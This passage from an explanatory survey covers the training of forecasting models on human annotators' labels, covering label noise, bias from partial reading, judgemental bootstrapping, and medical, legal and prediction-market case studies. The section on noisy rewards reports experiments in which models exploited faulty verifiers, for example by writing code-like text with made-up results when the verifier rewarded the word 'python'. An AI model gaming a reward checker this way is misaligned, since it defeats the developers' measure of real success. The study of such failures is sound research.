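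The choice matters even more when forecasters always read the same chapters, such as 1 to 5. A model that sees whole filings then learns from the labels that warnings in chapter 12 don't count. If the model also sees only chapters 1 to 5, it learns nothing about chapter 12 from the labels, so whatever it knew about loan conditions from pretraining is more likely to carry over.

Lang and Forré's main proposal goes further and models what the human believes. They assume that a person's judgement is a weighted sum of features that the person believes to be present. The developer infers the weights from the judgements and then applies them to the features that really are present. In the filing example the only feature is the warning. If b is the annotator's probability that the filing contains one, her forecast is

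q = 0.04 + 0.64 × b

An annotator who finds the warning has b = 1 and forecasts 0.68. One who finds nothing in five chapters has b = 0.20 and forecasts 0.168. From these two pairs of values, the developer can work out the 0.04 and the 0.64. A model that has read the whole filing can then set b to 1 if the warning is there and 0 if it isn't, which gives the ideal forecasts of 0.68 and 0.04 without any recorded outcomes.

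This works only if the developer knows what the annotators believe. An annotator who forgets the unread chapters would have b = 0 after reading five clean chapters and forecast 0.04. A developer who still assumed b = 0.20 would calculate weights of −0.12 and 0.80, and forecast a default probability of −12% for filings without a warning. The developer could tell that a negative probability is a mistake, but smaller errors about the annotators' beliefs would produce wrong forecasts that look plausible.

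Lang and Forré also show that the method needs enough variety in what people believe. The human must at least sometimes believe that each harmful feature that can occur is present. A kind of risk that companies disclose only in an appendix nobody opens doesn't meet this condition. People may also misunderstand what they do read. To imitate this, Lang and Forré suggest prompting a large model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, which they have not tested in experiments.

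### Showing the model only what the annotator did not read

A developer can instead train the model only on w, the part of the input that the annotator did not read. For instance, an annotator might read the text of a filing while the model receives only the company's payment records. Although the labels are then based on none of the model's input, the model ranks every case correctly under one condition.

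The condition is that the two parts are independent given the outcome. Among companies that default, those with alarming texts must have the same distribution of payment records as those with reassuring texts, and the same must hold among companies that survive. The annotator's forecast depends only on the text. Splitting the average forecast by outcome gives

E[q | w] = P(y = 1 | w) × E[q | y = 1, w] + P(y = 0 | w) × E[q | y = 0, w]

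Once the outcome is known, w gives no further information about q, so it can be dropped from the two averages on the right. Writing a for E[q | y = 0] and b for E[q | y = 1] − E[q | y = 0] leaves

E[q | w] = a + b × P(y = 1 | w)

If annotators give higher forecasts on average to companies that later default than to companies that don't, b is positive, and the model's outputs rise with the true probability.

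Suppose the average forecast is 0.30 for companies that default and 0.175 for those that survive, so a is 0.175 and b, the difference, is 0.125. If payment records imply a 60% chance of default, the model returns 0.175 + 0.125 × 0.60 = 0.25. If they imply 5%, it returns 0.181. The outputs are close together, but the lender can recover the true probability by subtracting a and dividing by b. If the annotators are calibrated, the lender can calculate a and b from the forecasts and the base rate, without matching forecasts to outcomes. b equals Var(q)/Var(y), and a equals the base rate times (1 − b).

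Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell used the same condition in their 1998 paper on co-training, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They classified web pages using two sources, the words on a page and the words in links pointing to it. A classifier trained on one source labels new pages, which are then used to train a classifier on the other source. If the sources are independent given the page's true category, the first classifier's mistakes act as random noise in the second's training labels, which some learning methods can tolerate.

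Medical imaging has a similar setup. CheXpert, a 2019 Stanford dataset, contains chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports, and image models trained on it take only the X-rays as input. Errors in these labels are unlikely to be independent of the images, because the radiologists looked at the images before writing the reports. If faint signs of disease are easy to miss, the reports will omit them more often, and the model will learn to give such images a low probability of disease.

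Independence also fails in the filing example, and this failure reverses the ranking. Each filing has at most one warning. If the warning is in one of the 15 unread chapters, the annotator can't have found it, so the label is always 0.168. If the unread chapters contain no warning, she may have found one in the five she read, and the average label is 0.207. A model trained on the unread chapters alone therefore gives a lower forecast when they contain a warning, although 68% of those companies default and only 9% of the others do.

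A shared cause can also violate the condition. If both the text and the payment records show that a company is an airline, and annotators overestimate the risk of airlines, the model will learn to recognise airlines from their payments and overestimate their risk too.

### When the expert knows more than the learner

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert. Researchers in this field have focused more on the opposite problem, in which the expert has information that the learner lacks. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline staff who set ticket prices using knowledge of seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset doesn't record. The learner's best approximation under squared error is again a conditional expectation, here the average of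 what the expert would do given everything the learner has observed.

For forecasts this situation is much easier than the lender's. Suppose calibrated experts see the model's input x and some further information u, and forecast P(y = 1 | x, u). Averaging their forecasts over u gives

E[P(y = 1 | x, u) | x] = P(y = 1 | x)

This is the ideal forecast for a model whose only input is x, and it needs no recalibration. The traders whose prices Levy used as labels were closer to this case. But when an annotator reads less than the model, her forecast already mixes together filings that the model could tell apart, and averaging it over her possible views doesn't separate them.

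Actions are harder, because an average of good actions can be a bad one. Johnson and colleagues used a game in which a player can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. One patch of ice is unsafe, and its location changes from game to game. The experts always know where it is, but the model sees it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross at random when it can't see the patch.

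The model was trained on pairs of expert paths from games with the same unsafe patch of ice. A path across the lake reveals something about where the ice is safe, so seeing it changes the model's prediction of the other path in the pair. That change shows that the model lacks information the experts had, and a decoding rule can then reject the path across the lake. When the patch was hidden from the model, the rule rejected routes across the lake and kept routes around it.

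Shao and colleagues also address noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. In their example, fluctuating operating costs change the final ticket price after the expert has set a profit margin. These costs also affect what happens next, so a learner that copies recorded prices confuses the effects of the costs with the expert's intentions. To separate the two, their method uses only history old enough to be unrelated to the current noise. A credit annotator's forecast doesn't influence the filing she reads, so the lender avoids this particular problem.

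In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of missing information in NetHack, a dungeon game in which players see only part of the world. They trained models to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program that keeps extensive track of the past. Giving the model a longer history lowered its loss considerably, up to a context length of 4,096, and showing it the player's inventory, which earlier work had often left out, lowered the loss further. Their best model scored 7,784 points, while the games it learned from averaged 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues name partial observability as one possible reason larger models would still level off well below the expert.

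## Which labelling errors average out and which the model copies

An annotator who forecasts the same filing twice, a month apart, may answer 15% and then 20%. Such differences average out over thousands of labels because nothing in the filings predicts them. But if she never opens chapter 12, all her forecasts ignore it, and the model learns to ignore it too. Most research on faulty labels deals with yes-or-no answers, so suppose for now that annotators only report whether a filing contains a warning. The true answer, y, is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

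### Three kinds of label noise

Purely random noise gives every label the same chance of being wrong. With class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true answer, as when annotators miss 40% of warnings but report a warning in only 5% of clean filings. With input-dependent noise, it also depends on the filing itself, such as its length or where the warning appears. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) points out that many methods that model noise treat it as independent of the input once the true label is known. Those methods leave out input-dependent noise.

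Let α be the false-alarm rate, β the miss rate and p the true probability that y = 1 given the input. A positive label comes either from a warning that the annotator noticed or from a false alarm, so

P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.40, this is 0.05 + 0.55p. A model that learns the labels perfectly returns 0.545 where the true probability is 0.9, and 0.105 where it is 0.1. The noise compresses the range of probabilities but keeps their order, as it always does when α + β is below 1. Anyone who knows the two rates can recover the true probability by subtracting α from the model's output and dividing by 1 − α − β. Purely random noise is the special case α = β. Numerical forecasts whose errors average zero don't cause this compression, because the average label is already correct.

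This no longer works if α and β vary with the input. A label rate of 25% may come from filings that certainly contain a warning but where three quarters of annotators miss it, or from filings that have a 25% chance of containing a warning that no annotator would miss.

Partial reading usually produces input-dependent noise. If everyone reads chapters 1 to 5, they never miss a warning in chapter 3 and always miss one in chapter 12. If they instead read five random chapters out of 20, they miss 75% of warnings wherever the warnings are, which is class-dependent noise and easier to handle. But real filings differ in length, and someone who reads five random chapters misses half of the warnings in ten-chapter filings and 87.5% of those in 40-chapter filings. A model trained on that person's reports would treat the same warning as a weaker sign in a longer document.

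### What more annotators buy

Suppose each forecast has an error with variance s, and the errors of any two annotators on the same filing have correlation r. The variance of the average of n forecasts is

(1/n²) × [ns + n(n − 1)rs] = s(r + (1 − r)/n)

If annotators' errors are independent, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 10% of s, the variance for a single forecast. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts leaves 55% of s and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. Adding more annotators never brings it below half. The remaining variance, rs, comes from errors the annotators share, including shared blind spots.

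In the filing example, the forecast after full reading, 68% or 4%, is treated as the correct value. With fixed views, all annotators make the same error, so the correlation between their errors is r = 1. With random views, r is still 0.8, because most annotators miss any given warning and all of them forecast 16.8% for clean filings. Averaging ten of these forecasts therefore leaves 82% of the error variance of a single forecast, although recalibration can correct much of this particular error.

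Averaging also works poorly when annotators' typical mistake is to miss a warning. If ten annotators each read five random chapters, at least one of them finds an existing warning 94% of the time. The lender would therefore do better to use the highest of the ten forecasts than their mean, provided false alarms are very rare. If each annotator reported a nonexistent warning 5% of the time, 40% of clean filings would get at least one false report. With fixed views, where every annotator reads the same chapters, the highest forecast is the same as the average.

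Repeated labels are also an inefficient way to use labels for training, because the network already averages over similar filings. With 1,000 labels, the lender could have 1,000 filings labelled once or 100 filings labelled ten times. If r = 0.5 and the shared errors are unrelated from one filing to the next, the average label over a group of similar filings has 5.5 times the variance under the second plan. Repeats are useful mainly for measuring how much annotators disagree.

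### Judgemental bootstrapping

The oldest evidence that a model can beat the person it imitates comes from psychology, where researchers call the method judgemental bootstrapping. They fit a formula to an expert's past judgements and then use the formula in place of the expert. The lens model, named after an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes when this works. It treats both the expert's judgement and the true outcome as weighted sums of the same cues, each with something left over. The correlation between judgement and outcome is then

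r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the expert's judgements. Researchers usually interpret R_s as her consistency. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when she weights the cues correctly. C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums, and it is positive if she picks up something real that a weighted sum misses. The weighted sum fitted to her judgements is perfectly consistent but can't include what she picks up beyond it, so if it replaces her, its correlation with the outcome is G × R_e.

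Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged from the 11 scale scores of a personality questionnaire whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's judgements correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. Perfect consistency raised the first term of the equation from 0.24 to 0.31, which outweighed the loss of about 0.05 from the second. Of the 29 formulas, 86% did better than the psychologist they came from. Even when Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula did better 72% of the time.

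Pooling the judgements worked better than modelling them. The average judgement of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average had 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could improve little. Goldberg also quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that such a formula will copy any misconceptions the judges share.

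Robyn Dawes later extended the argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper model gets its weights from something other than the best fit to outcomes, such as an expert's predictions, intuition or a rule that all cues count equally. Dawes presents evidence that even these models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. Part of the benefit may therefore come from combining cues in a fixed way, whatever the expert's weights.

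The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, judgements correlated 0.55 with outcomes, while the implied correlation for the formulas was 0.64. Mean consistency was 0.80 and mean G was 0.81. The formulas had a larger advantage when the judges had little expertise and when researchers gave them the cues. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, as credit analysts do, compared with 0.03 when they were given the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret this as a sign that the judges who found their own cues used information the formulas lacked.

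The 0.64 is calculated from the lens equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only tests on new cases can show how well such formulas predict. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and other artifacts of study design.

Removing inconsistency adds no information, but it helps because day-to-day variation in a person's judgement is unrelated to the outcome and can only weaken the correlation. In Goldberg's study, the psychologists and the formulas used the same 11 scores. If the formula also received a twelfth score that the psychologists never saw, that score's weight would be near zero once the other 11 were accounted for, as long as the judgements followed a weighted sum of those 11. Averaging over random views gives a separate gain, which requires annotators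 who read different parts of the input.

A formula with 11 weights also can't reproduce the one-off errors an analyst makes on a bad day, but a large network can if it trains long enough to memorise individual labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image networks could fit random labels. The lender therefore has to stop training while the error on held-back forecasts is still falling, or the model will start to copy the analysts' inconsistency as well.

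### Estimating how accurate the annotators are

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. It needs several annotators per case. It starts with the majority answer as a first guess at the truth and compares each annotator's answers with it to estimate her miss rate and false-alarm rate. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the annotators' answers into a new probability for each case, giving more weight to those who seem reliable. It repeats these steps, using the new probabilities in place of the majority answer, until the estimates settle.

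The method assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, annotators make mistakes independently and each at a constant rate. Random views of 20-chapter filings meet both conditions. A simplified example with two annotators and no false alarms shows how the lender can estimate the miss rate and the true share of filings with a warning without paying anyone to read a whole filing. Annotator A reports a warning in 6.25% of filings, and annotator B also flags a quarter of those filings. Because the filings A flagged are a random sample of all filings with a warning, B must find about a quarter of all warnings and so miss about three quarters. If A finds the same fraction, the true share is 6.25% divided by 25%, or 25%.

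If both annotators instead read chapters 1 to 4 and one other chapter at random, each still finds a quarter of the warnings, but they mostly find the same ones. B confirms 81% of A's reports, and the same calculation puts the share of filings with a warning at 7.7%. If both read chapters 1 to 5, B confirms all of A's reports, and the estimate falls to 6.25%, which wrongly implies that they missed no warnings.

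A more careful annotator can look worse than the others. Suppose three annotators read chapters 1 to 5 of each filing and a fourth reads all of it. She reports a warning in a fifth of the filings that the other three call clean. The method fits these data best by treating the three as correct and assigning her a false-alarm rate of 20%.

### Correcting the loss

When the error rates α and β are known, the developer can correct for them during training. The developer converts the model's probability p into the expected label rate, α + (1 − α − β)p, and computes the loss by comparing that rate with the label. The loss is lowest when the converted number matches the actual label rate, which happens when p is the true probability. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses p directly. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues analysed corrections based on known flip rates in 2013, and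 Giorgio Patrini and colleagues developed them for deep networks in 2017.

With random views of 20 chapters, the correct values are α = 0 and β = 0.75. Filings with a warning have a label rate of 0.25, and the corrected model returns 1 for them. The lender could estimate α and β by having people read a few hundred filings in full.

Correcting for the average miss rate is not enough when annotators miss warnings in some chapters more often than in others. If they read chapters 1 to 4 and one other, the average miss rate is again 75%, but they report a warning in chapter 12 only 6.25% of the time. The corrected model gives such a filing a 25% chance of containing a warning, although it certainly contains one. If annotators always read chapters 1 to 5 instead, they never report the warning, and the corrected model gives the filing a zero chance of containing one.

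Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, explain why better estimation can't correct the errors a fixed view causes. They let the error rates depend on the input and ask what must be assumed about them in advance. If the learner allows any error rates, a wrong answer combined with wrong error rates can predict the labels as well as the right answer does, so the learner isn't guaranteed to learn. It succeeds if different true answers lead to distinguishable labels under all the error rates it allows. Fixed views don't meet this condition, because a clean filing and one with a warning in chapter 12 get the same labels.

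*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that estimating flip rates is unsuitable for reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, because the wrong answers don't fall into a fixed set of classes. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event avoid this problem.

### Modelling what people leave out

Misra and colleagues studied omissions in image captions, a problem known as reporting bias. People writing captions rarely mention that a banana is yellow, and they often leave out a bicycle in the background. In a large set of captioned photographs, people mentioned the most frequently omitted common object only about half as often as it appeared in the pictures. An ordinary classifier trained on the captions learns to predict what people mention, so it copies their omissions.

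To separate the two questions, Misra and colleagues gave the network two outputs for each concept. One, v, is the probability that the concept is present, and the other, r, is the probability that people mention it given whether it is present. Together they predict the caption:

P(mentioned | image) = r(mentioned | present, image) × v(present | image) + r(mentioned | absent, image) × v(absent | image)

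Training compares only this combined prediction with the captions. For the first half of training, the researchers fixed r so that a mention meant presence, then let the network adjust it. Their model predicted the captions themselves better than a strong earlier method, with a mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 36.3 against 34.0. On photographs with user-supplied tags, it performed twice as well as the baseline classifier.

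For the lender, v would be the probability that the filing contains a warning and r the probability that an annotator reports it. The network could learn from chapters 1 to 4 what a warning looks like and attribute the lack of reports about chapter 12 to the annotators' reading habits. But the captions or forecasts alone don't determine this division between v and r. A network could fit the same forecasts by learning that warnings in chapter 12 are harmless. The developer has to rule this out, for example by letting r, but not v, depend on the chapter number.

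Even then, the network can learn to recognise only the kinds of warning that people report at least sometimes. Lang and Forré's method has the same limit.

### Experiments on language models

Most recent experiments add errors to clean labels, so that researchers know how many there are. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that reads a message and picks from a list of options, such as the department that should handle it. They corrupted some of the 2,818 training labels and tested each model on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels. In some runs they replaced each corrupted label with any other option at random, and in another they always used the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one.

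| Corrupted labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, random option | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

At the same 20% error rate, systematic errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. With twelve options, random errors leave 80% of the labels on the right answer and less than 2% on each wrong one, while systematic errors put 20% on a single wrong answer. That answer is also the most tempting one, and the experiment can't show whether its being tempting matters more than the errors all falling on it. The drop in confidence is consistent with the compression of probabilities in the label-rate formula, but the training program also set its confidence levels partly on corrupted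 labels, which may also have lowered confidence.

Each noisy result comes from a single run, and a language model wrote all the messages and labels. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options using the test messages, which may exaggerate the difference. The systematic errors in their test depended only on the correct option, not on the individual message, so even this test leaves out the noise that fixed views produce.

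*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared wrong labels with typing errors and bad grammar in the training text. Across three tasks and three families of models (GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2), wrong labels did the most damage, while the other two occasionally helped slightly. This suggests working on improving the annotators' forecasts before cleaning up the text of the filings.

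Handling each type of labelling error separately can work better than handling them all alike. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) found this when training models to recognise names in text, using labels written by three language models. But the labelling models did not all share a single pattern of errors, so a correction tuned to one annotator may not suit another.

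### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a checking program called a verifier rewards those it accepts. Levy trained forecasting models this way, with rewards based on market prices. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a verifier's quality by J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J equals 1 − α − β, the slope in the label-rate formula. If errors are random, the theory predicts that a model can still learn the task perfectly when J is positive, though more slowly, and that training collapses when J is negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the predicted slowdown.

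In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which flipping up to 40% of rewards at random reduced performance only slightly. They also cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which found a larger drop that a correction could reverse. Their own experiments used sums with decimal numbers, where they could measure the true success rate and control the verifier's mistakes exactly. Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A verifier that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

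Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. When the verifier accepted answers close enough to the correct one, it soon accepted nearly everything the models wrote, and progress stopped early. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models also stopped improving early, though their arithmetic remained mostly correct. When the word was "python" instead, they wrote code-like text with made-up results, and the success rate fell almost to zero.

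The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that supposedly wrong labels in such experiments can turn out to be correct, so it rechecks them before training. Egashira and colleagues report that performance collapsed completely when random answers replaced the correct ones, while wrong answers written by another language model still allowed smaller gains. This is consistent with the tolerance for random flips, because flipping 40% of the rewards leaves J positive, whereas a random number in place of the answer gives the model no information about the sum.

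Fixed forecasts are harder to exploit than a verifier. A forecasting model can't make an annotator's label more wrong by changing its output, so in ordinary fine-tuning it copies her errors without increasing them. It also can't avoid those errors as the arithmetic models avoided a rejected format, because it can't move a warning from chapter 12 to chapter 3. The closest parallel in Egashira and colleagues' paper is a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject area. They note that training can at best plateau in that area, because the verifier gives no useful signal there.

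Replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one at every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the damage in the cases where progress had stopped early. In the case that had collapsed, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a correct verifier at every second step. A lender could similarly mix outcomes from matured loans into training on forecasts, though the arithmetic experiments don't show how many outcomes it would need.

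## How much is lost compared with training on recorded outcomes

To measure how much accuracy is lost with human labels, a lender could train the same model twice on the same filings, once on human forecasts and once on recorded outcomes, and test both versions on newly matured loans. In the filing example with random views, the version trained on forecasts would have a log loss of 0.607 bits, and the version trained on outcomes would approach 0.408. The closest studies mostly compare a model trained on outcomes, or on a better measurement, with people who saw the same input. The gap between the model and the people is only a rough guide to the accuracy lost with human labels, because a model trained on those people's answers would not copy their random inconsistency.

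### Eye photographs labelled from a scan

Diabetes can make fluid collect at the centre of the retina, which is called diabetic macular oedema. A three-dimensional scan, optical coherence tomography (OCT), shows the resulting thickening directly, but it is too expensive for most screening programmes, which use flat photographs of the back of the eye instead. Graders check the photographs for hard exudates, small deposits near the centre of the retina, and treat them as a sign of oedema. In one earlier study, however, only 42% of patients with these deposits had oedema on the scan.

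Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. The network received only the photographs, but the labels came from optical coherence tomography scans, with an eye counted as having oedema if the centre of its retina was at least 250 micrometres thick. The network and three retinal specialists, who did not see the scans either, then graded 1,033 photographs of other patients. The network found 85% of the oedema cases and wrongly flagged 20% of the eyes without oedema. The specialists found 82 to 85% of the cases and wrongly flagged 50 to 55% of the eyes without oedema. Since 27% of the eyes had oedema, the specialists would wrongly flag about 360 to 400 eyes per 1,000 photographs, compared with about 150 for the network.

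On 990 American photographs, with a different scanner and a different threshold, the network found 57% of the cases and human graders found 55%. The network wrongly flagged 9% of the healthy eyes, compared with 21% for the graders.

The specialists could see the whole photograph, so their errors didn't come from partial reading. Varadarajan and colleagues blacked out everything outside a circle around the centre of the retina, with a radius of one optic-disc width, and a network trained on what was left did about as well as with the full photograph. Graders look for deposits in roughly this area, so the network had apparently learned to use signs there that the specialists overlooked. Training on the specialists' grades would not have rewarded the network for using those signs, and recalibration could not have added them.

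The more recent *MultiRetNet* (2026) takes both photographs and OCT scans as input, and notes that a scan can reveal oedema in eyes whose photographs show very little. This helps clinics that own a scanner, but the 2020 network was meant for clinics with only a camera.

### Knee X-rays labelled with pain

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Slides from the National Academies describe a study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of this grade. The input was an X-ray of both knees, and the label was a score from 0 to 100 based on a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements. The training set had 25,049 X-rays, and the test set had 11,320 from other patients.

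The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, and the radiologists' grades explained 10%, even after the researchers rescaled the grades to fit pain as well as possible. The difference was larger for the racial gap in pain. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades removed 9% of this gap, and adjusting for the network's predictions removed 43%. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect something visible in the knee that the grades leave out.

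How much of the gap outcome labels removed depended on who was in the training data. A network trained without any Black patients removed 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large mixed sets removed 4.9 times as much on average.

A model that copied the radiologists' grades exactly would explain the same 10% of the variation in pain as those grades do. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* compares clinicians' grades with a network's grades on the same scale in 359 people aged 71 to 80. It uses the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with pain has a higher grade than one without, so 0.5 is chance. The clinicians' grades scored between 0.65 and 0.70 for pain and for impaired function. Among women, the network's grades did about as well.

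Developers still train on the grades. The network in *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* (2026) sorts X-rays into the five Kellgren–Lawrence categories, although the paper acknowledges that readers disagree about them. The National Academies slides suggest this is because every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays matched with patients' pain are much harder to find. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the disparities themselves across clinical types of the disease.

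### Forecasting employment tribunal claims

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who read the same text. They took 33,158 claims from published decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over dismissal, discrimination, unpaid wages and similar matters. The input was a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 tokens. Language models had extracted both from the tribunal's decision.

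Two PhD students in employment law forecast whether each of 1,128 claims would win, lose or end in some other way, such as a postponement. An expert who read the full decisions supplied the correct answers. The models trained on the other 32,030 claims, using outcomes that a language model had extracted from the decisions. The score was macro-F1, which measures how well a forecaster identifies each of the three outcomes, weighting them equally, and has a maximum of 1.

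The best model scored 0.623 and the students about 0.51. DeepSeek, a general language model, scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. The 0.47 is below the students' score, although Watson and colleagues write that every model beat the students.

The students had read everything the models had, so the information they lacked was about past cases. A model trained on 32,030 claims can learn how often each type of claim succeeds, whereas the students had to rely on what they knew of employment law. The definition of losing may also have favoured the models. Settled and withdrawn claims counted as losses, even when an employer had paid to settle a strong claim. The students were told this rule but had to guess how often it would apply.

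The more serious problem is leakage, where the input contains information from after the time of the forecast. The summaries came from decisions written after the result was known. A sentence saying that a claim "was struck out" reveals the answer, and a phrase such as "claimant failed to" is a strong hint. At least one annotator found leakage in each of 289 test claims, or 25.6% of them. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, and most of the revealing phrases are longer.

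Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek go through the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their best models used, and it marked 200 as possible leaks. A model given only those 200 phrases scored 0.561, which is higher than the students scored. Deleting the phrases from the test claims lowered the original model's score from 0.623 to 0.609. Deleting them before retraining gave 0.616, so the model could do nearly as well without them.

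The remaining text in the summaries may still contain leaks, and some of the 200 listed phrases may be legitimate evidence. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no judgement. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which could be part of the name of a claim about wages.

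A cleaner test would use documents written before the decision. A 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights did this, and its models performed worse than they had on text from the judgments. As Watson and colleagues point out, such documents can also lack legally relevant facts, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. The students saw the same leaky summaries as the models, so their score may also be too high, and the size of the gap between students and models on text without leakage is uncertain.

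### Language models trained on resolved questions

Leakage is also the main danger when a language model forecasts events that are already over, because a web search can reveal the outcome. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, read pages and retrieve financial data before giving a probability, and its reward was one minus the Brier score. Each question had a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before it was resolved, and the model was not supposed to see anything published after that date.

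The researchers blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines of text with later dates, and had another language model check each result for hints of the outcome. These filters can still miss an undated page, but they are stricter than removing a list of phrases. All the questions had cutoffs after the original model's release, so it could not have memorised the answers. The 265 test questions resolved after every training question.

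The table gives Brier scores, with a score of 0.25 when a model declined to answer. The second column covers questions where the market probability was between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price at the cutoff | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Model trained on outcomes | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

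Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model scored better than all four frontier models they tested, at about 5% of the inference cost of Claude Opus 4.5. But its lead over Opus was only 0.002, which on 265 questions would be two standard errors only if the two models' scores on a question typically differed by no more than about 0.016. Both models also did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster's expected score can't exceed 0.25, so the trained model was still overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated, although training had cut its average calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

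The human forecast was far better than any of these. None of the models in the table could see the market price. When Afifi and colleagues showed them the price, all the models scored close to the market, between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the Qwen models' by about 0.04, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured.

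Comparisons with a market also depend on the date of the price used. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that a market's final price reflects news up to the moment of resolution, including news from after a model's training data ends. It therefore compares each of 15 models with the market price on that model's training cutoff date. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the market's starting probability, which is 50% by default and isn't a crowd forecast.

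Other models trained on outcomes have done better against frontier models. Afifi and colleagues cite Turtel and colleagues (2025), who trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. It matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, with half the calibration error. They also cite Jeen and colleagues (2026), who trained a larger open model on about 10,000 questions and slightly surpassed Gemini 3 Pro. In that study, training added seven points to the score when the model had research material to read and three when it didn't. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* concludes that such work has narrowed but not closed the gap with the best human forecasters.

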